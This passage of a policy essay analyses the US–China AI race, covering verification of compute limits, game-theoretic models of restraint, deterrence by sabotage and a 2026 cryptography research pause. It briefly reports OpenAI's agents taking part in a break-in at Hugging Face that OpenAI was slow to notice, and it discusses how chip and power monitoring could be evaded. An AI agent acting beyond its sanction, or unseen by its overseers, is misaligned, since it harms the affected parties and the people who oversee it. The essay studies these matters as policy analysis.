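Bessent has put the American version of this argument most bluntly. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said in Washington on September 8, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that the large US defence budget would not protect the country. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him as saying "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins SI, whoever wins super intelligent wins", according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. The Straits Times interpreted Bessent's remarks as aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

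The Chinese version of this argument is that American calls for restraint would keep China in second place. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times report (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that a country wants everyone else to slow down when its lead gets harder to keep. He did not believe that any American company would slow down itself: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." China Daily, another state newspaper, described the September call as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But the newspaper also wanted the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone.

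Bessent has given the Chinese critics some evidence. In May he said he did not think there would be AI talks with China if China were ahead, and that Washington would write in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China should catch up before negotiating.

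Even if both countries complied perfectly, the form of a limit would affect which of them it favoured. If both improved their models at the same reduced speed, the American lead would last as long as the agreement did, whereas stopping at the same level of ability would let China catch up.

### Would a lead be decisive?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", one large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The usual explanation of how AI could provide one is that a model good enough at AI research would speed up the development of its successor. The leader's progress would then accelerate, and a lead of a few months could become too large to close. The leader might find a way to disable a rival's networks or weapons before the rival could respond.

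Some recent evidence suggests that AI progress is accelerating. OpenAI's models have improved at a much faster rate since early 2026, as measured by how well they predict text, and several laboratories say their models have sped up research. Faster progress makes a three-month lead more valuable. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier during this acceleration, with help from distillation and published research.

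The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet Stalin still tightened control over Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. That is a reason to doubt that superhuman AI would let a country dictate terms to its rivals. China today has about 600 nuclear warheads, and a country with superhuman AI would first have to be sure of destroying or blocking nearly all of them. Bessent has not explained how AI would make that possible.

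Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a different objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that past industrial revolutions favoured countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. Germany led in parts of science and industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further because it had more engineers who could use new machinery across many industries. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier will matter less than decades of adoption.

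Ding's examples come from technologies that could not help improve themselves, so they do not rule out a sudden jump. The danger of a narrower advantage is easier to show. A country that could read its rival's encrypted messages, or break into its power grid at will, would gain a great deal without dominating the world. Such a lead is worth protecting, but it does not justify saying that nothing else would matter.

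### What Beijing is trying to build

China has not agreed to pause, as Bessent says, but no American administration is known to have formally proposed a mutual limit on frontier development, so nobody knows how Beijing would answer. The claim that China will not stop also does not establish what China is racing towards.

Tarun Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, distinguishes the race to the frontier from the races to spread technology around the world and to get companies and the state to adopt it (*Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, ChinaTalk interview, 2025). Beijing's AI Plus plan mostly concerns adoption, and none of its published targets is for superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that American officials and companies had claimed without good evidence that China was racing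 to build superhuman AI.

In China's private sector, however, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has long said he wants to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. In both China and the United States, private developers have announced that they want to build such systems, and the government wants the benefits.

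Official Chinese language does not settle the matter. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence". Victor Gao of the Center for China and Globalization told a conference in Malaysia that China pursues AI leadership because it "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", NDTV Profit reported. That aim is defensive, but it would keep China in the race for as long as it believed Washington wanted dominance.

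The public evidence suggests that the Chinese state gives priority to wide adoption, while supporting companies that also want to build frontier models. Beijing could change that priority without announcing it. But a limit on the most dangerous research would conflict much less with wide adoption than with a state project to build superintelligence, because factories and hospitals don't need a model that can design its own successor.

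### What one side can check about the other

The fear of undetected cheating has a solid historical basis. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which did have inspections, went better. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah.

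A trained model can be sent over a cable, so it is harder to track than a missile, which is large and leaves its factory by road or rail. Most proposals for verification therefore concentrate on the chips and electricity that training needs. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten methods. Satellite images, energy use, customs records and financial intelligence require little cooperation from the other side. Inspectors would need permission to visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and chips that report their own location or activity would need special hardware or software.

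Yonadav Shavit worked out one such system in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind model. It would work as follows:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that they know who holds large numbers of them.
2. Software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of each large training run, including the data and settings.
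4. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training, to check that the snapshots match what the developer declared.

A limit on the size of training runs is easier to police than officials often imply. At about 700 watts each, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw 70 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites and the local grid operator. The November rule on rented computing begins to apply at 750 H100s, which would draw only about half a megawatt, roughly as much as a large supermarket.

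That difference is the main weakness of monitoring power and chips. Distillation and post-training can improve a model with modest computing power, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. A developer can also divide work among sites, or claim that a training run is serving customers. Inspectors would learn little from power bills about the activities that worry Amodei most, such as a laboratory weakening its safeguards or letting agents improve the next model unsupervised.

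Distrust of the hardware is another obstacle. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips. Nvidia denied they existed. Beijing is unlikely to accept American reporting software on its chips, and Washington would not trust a Huawei equivalent. Both governments would have to examine the design, and each would learn things the other wants to keep secret.

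Under an agreed inspection system, inspectors could probably detect a very large secret training project, but they would detect a small one much less reliably. Neither government has built such a system, so for now each must rely on its spies.

### A two-player game

A simple game shows how much the case against restraint depends on these judgements. Two governments each choose once whether to restrain or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 8 if both restrain and 3 if both race. A government that restrains while the other races gets 0. The numbers are invented, and only their order and relative size matter. The table shows one government's results.

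| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 8 | 0 |
| Race | 9 | 3 |

If its rival holds back, a government gets 9 by racing and 8 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better whatever a government believes about its rival. Both governments race and get 3 each, although both would have preferred the 8 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Bessent's remarks imply this game.

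Now suppose that racing alone carries a risk of an accident that hurts everybody, such as a loss of control over a powerful system. This cuts the value of racing alone from 9 to 6. Restraining is now the better reply to a rival who restrains, and racing is still the better reply to one who races. The choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival restrains:

- Restraining is worth 8*p*.
- Racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which equals 3 + 3*p*.
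- Restraining is better when 8*p* is greater than 3 + 3*p*, so when *p* is above 0.6.

A government that thinks its rival is 50% likely to comply should still race, because the expected payoff is 4.5 for racing and 4 for restraint. If it thinks compliance is 70% likely, it should restrain, since the payoffs are then 5.1 for racing and 5.6 for restraint.

The dispute over AI risk is therefore also a dispute about which game the two countries are playing. If an accident is worth 0 and racing alone is otherwise worth 9, then a fall to 6 means a one-in-three chance of an accident. Joint restraint, worth 8, is better than racing alone if the risk is above one in nine. Trump likened warnings about AI to "hoaxes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), so he would leave the value of racing alone at 9. Amodei would presumably put it well below 8. Persuading only one government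 is not enough, because a government that accepts the danger but expects its rival to dismiss it should race too.

The effect of verification depends on the accident risk. When that risk is included, each government wants to hold back if the other does, so it needs only reassurance that the other will. Inspections that raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 would change its decision.

When racing alone is worth 9, reassurance makes no difference, because a government gains by cheating even if it is certain its rival will hold back. Verification helps only if the rival reacts. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, early enough for the other government to start racing as well. The expected value of cheating is then 9 − 6*q*, which is less than the 8 from mutual restraint once *q* is above one in six. Even fairly weak inspections could deter cheating, but only if they worked quickly and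 both governments kept the ability to resume racing.

The game leaves out a great deal. It treats each country as one player, although OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other and no Chinese laboratory speaks for the rest. Each player chooses once, but real governments can slow down a little, watch and adjust. The game also gives both players the same payoffs. If Beijing thought that joint restraint would lock in an American lead, it might value that outcome at 5. It would then prefer to race even if it trusted Washington completely and accepted the accident risk. If restraining alone were worth 2 instead of 0, because a leader could slow briefly without falling far behind, the probability needed would drop from 0.6 to about 0.33.

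### How much safety a lead can buy

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the value of a lead when several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level.

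Teams also differ in how much they dislike losing, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. They found that more teams and more enmity can raise the risk of disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, the danger also increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut safety to overtake its rival.

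When every team's capability is public, the leading team can choose a safety level of up to its lead divided by the enmity, with a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the team behind would prefer to cut its own safety and win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4 with the same lead.

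Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead matches the model's case of full enmity. The model therefore suggests that if Washington and Beijing feared each other's success less, the same lead would allow more caution. Talks between them could reduce that fear even without inspections. The model's finding about information suggests that verification carries a risk, since inspectors who confirm that a rival is complying may also reveal how close it is. But the model assumes a single finish line and fixed capabilities, and nobody knows whether AI has such a line.

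Amodei wants an extra year or two, so American companies that used all of a three-month lead would still need another nine to 21 months. Tighter chip rules might supply some of that. By Moonshot's forecast, a total loss of overseas computing would add roughly six months. The total would then be about nine months, still short of a year, and that assumes the rules work as well as Moonshot fears.

Officials' estimates of the lead have varied widely. Bessent put it at three to six months in April, according to the Miami Herald. In May he described China as "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. In September Trump said the lead was at least a year and perhaps two, which is about as much time as Amodei asked for. If Trump is right, the United States could slow down for a year without Chinese agreement and still be level or ahead at the end, but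 not if Bessent's April figure is right. The administration has opposed a slowdown under both estimates, so the size of the lead does not seem to decide its position.

### Trading chips for safety

Washington could instead offer China the chips it lacks in exchange for a commitment. Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI law, made a related proposal in *Chips for Peace* (2024). He modelled it on the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s, in which countries accepted inspections in return for help with civilian reactors. Under his proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with other countries, and keep chips from states that might undercut the rules.

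Rented computing power could work better than chips in a bargain with China, because Washington can cut off access to it but cannot take chips back. The Commerce Department could grant licences under its November rule for laboratories that reported their training runs, tested their agents for loss of control and allowed outside checks. A laboratory that broke the terms would lose access within days.

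Chhabra's position shows why many in Washington would refuse such a bargain. He believes hardware will be the main American advantage for the next several years, until China can make advanced chips itself. On that view, the bargain would trade this advantage for promises that are hard to check. More computing power would also help the PLA, whatever a civilian laboratory reported.

Beijing has its own reasons to hesitate, since a licence that Washington can cancel within days creates the same dependence that led Beijing to turn down H200s. It would also want American laboratories to accept the same reports and checks, which no federal law requires. Neither government is known to have proposed such a deal.

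### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, are more pessimistic about cooperation. They expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance through AI, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

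A state would start with espionage to learn how far its rival had got. It might then use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run, attack a data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that this deterrence already exists. They advise governments to agree on the steps of escalation and build large data centres away from cities. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would notice it and respond. They also want tighter control of chips and model weights, and more domestic chip production.

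In the game, a credible threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone, much as accident risk does. The threat requires no inspectors or treaty, which is the proposal's main attraction for people who think neither government would keep a promise.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that deterrence works only if each side can see how close the other is to superintelligence. A state may miss an algorithmic breakthrough that needs few new buildings, or attack because it mistakenly believes a rival has made one. The break-in at Hugging Face strengthens his point, because OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents had done, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less.

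There is no agreed threshold for an attack either. Nuclear deterrence discourages missile launches, which both sides would recognise, but AI models improve every few weeks, so a government would have to decide which improvement justified an attack. A state that feared falling behind would also have a reason to strike early, before its rival's defences improved. The data centres that train frontier models also serve hospitals and banks, so an attack could look like the start of a war between two nuclear powers. Sabotage may well happen in a crisis, but relying on it to keep both countries cautious requires the same good intelligence that is hard to get for verification, and mistakes would have worse consequences.

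### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the Trump administration asked American companies to pause AI research on mathematics that could help break encryption. During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress on it than expected, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

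The NSA then urged operators of national security systems to upgrade their encryption at once, and on December 2 it advised moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers as well. A joint government statement found no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. But foreign intelligence services already store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and an upgrade does not protect data they have already taken.

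On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and wrote that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, took this to mean that their tests were continuing.

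They were citing Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time, but opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that nobody can expect a mathematical discovery to stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard in her field, where people trust a system because many experts have tried and failed to break it.

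In this dispute the two sides swapped the positions they had held in September. Trump's officials now wanted a pause, although China had promised nothing, and Anthropic replied that adversaries would carry on.

The officials' position was consistent, because one of their fears, VandeHei reports, was that China would steal the work. If Chinese hackers took the companies' discoveries, the companies would have done China's research for it, so a pause would set the United States back little and might deny China a great deal. The companies answer that Chinese researchers could find the same weaknesses anyway, in which case an American pause would only delay the repairs. Which side is right depends on how close Chinese laboratories are to these results, and nobody has published evidence on that.

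The companies' argument for continuing does not easily apply to frontier development in general. Someone who finds a weak code can tell others to switch to a replacement that already exists. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. If a laboratory loses control of a model, there is no replacement to install, so learning how to build such a model sooner does not help defenders in the same way.

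VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what he compares to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or the officials, so the extent is uncertain. If he is right, Washington has been restraining US companies more than its public statements about the race with China suggest, at least when the NSA sees a danger to its own systems.

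### Where the governments accepted limits

In every case, one or both governments mentioned the rival, safety and the need to stay in control. They accepted very different limits, and much of the difference comes from how each limit was likely to affect their position against each other.

| Case | Limit proposed or adopted | Likely cost against the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing order | Government access before release | Up to 30 days, 90 in the draft | Adopted in the shorter, voluntary form |
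| China's AI rules | Content tests and filing for public services | Small at home, where foreign models face the same rules | Compulsory |
| Chip controls | Limits on Chinese computing power | Falls mostly on China and on US chip sellers | Tightened in November |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Possible loss of lawful uses | Pentagon refused |
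| PLA | Commanders keep the final decision | Small, with the details left to commanders | Stated policy |
| September call | Slower frontier development | Months of the US lead | Trump refused; Beijing rejected the plan's controls on China |
| Trump–Xi agreements | Talks, an incident channel, human involvement | None yet | Accepted |
| Cryptography | Secrecy and a pause in research | Disputed | Companies accepted secrecy; the pause is unclear |

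The two governments agreed to limits that required neither to give up an advantage. Bessent made the order of priorities fairly clear on November 10, when he presented the new dialogue as protection against shared dangers and warned that the two powers should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*. Washington also readily imposed limits when they applied to China.

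Both governments have nonetheless sometimes put other aims ahead of speed. To protect against hacking, Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable for 18 days in June, which hurt an American company and may have sent some of its customers to Chinese models. To keep political control, Beijing let its chatbot companies wait months for approval in 2023, when they were well behind OpenAI. In 2026 it kept its laboratories from buying chips they wanted, in order to gain independence from American suppliers. Both have accepted setbacks in the race when they saw a danger to themselves that did not depend on what the other side did. Neither has yet treated the loss of control over advanced AI as a danger of that kind.
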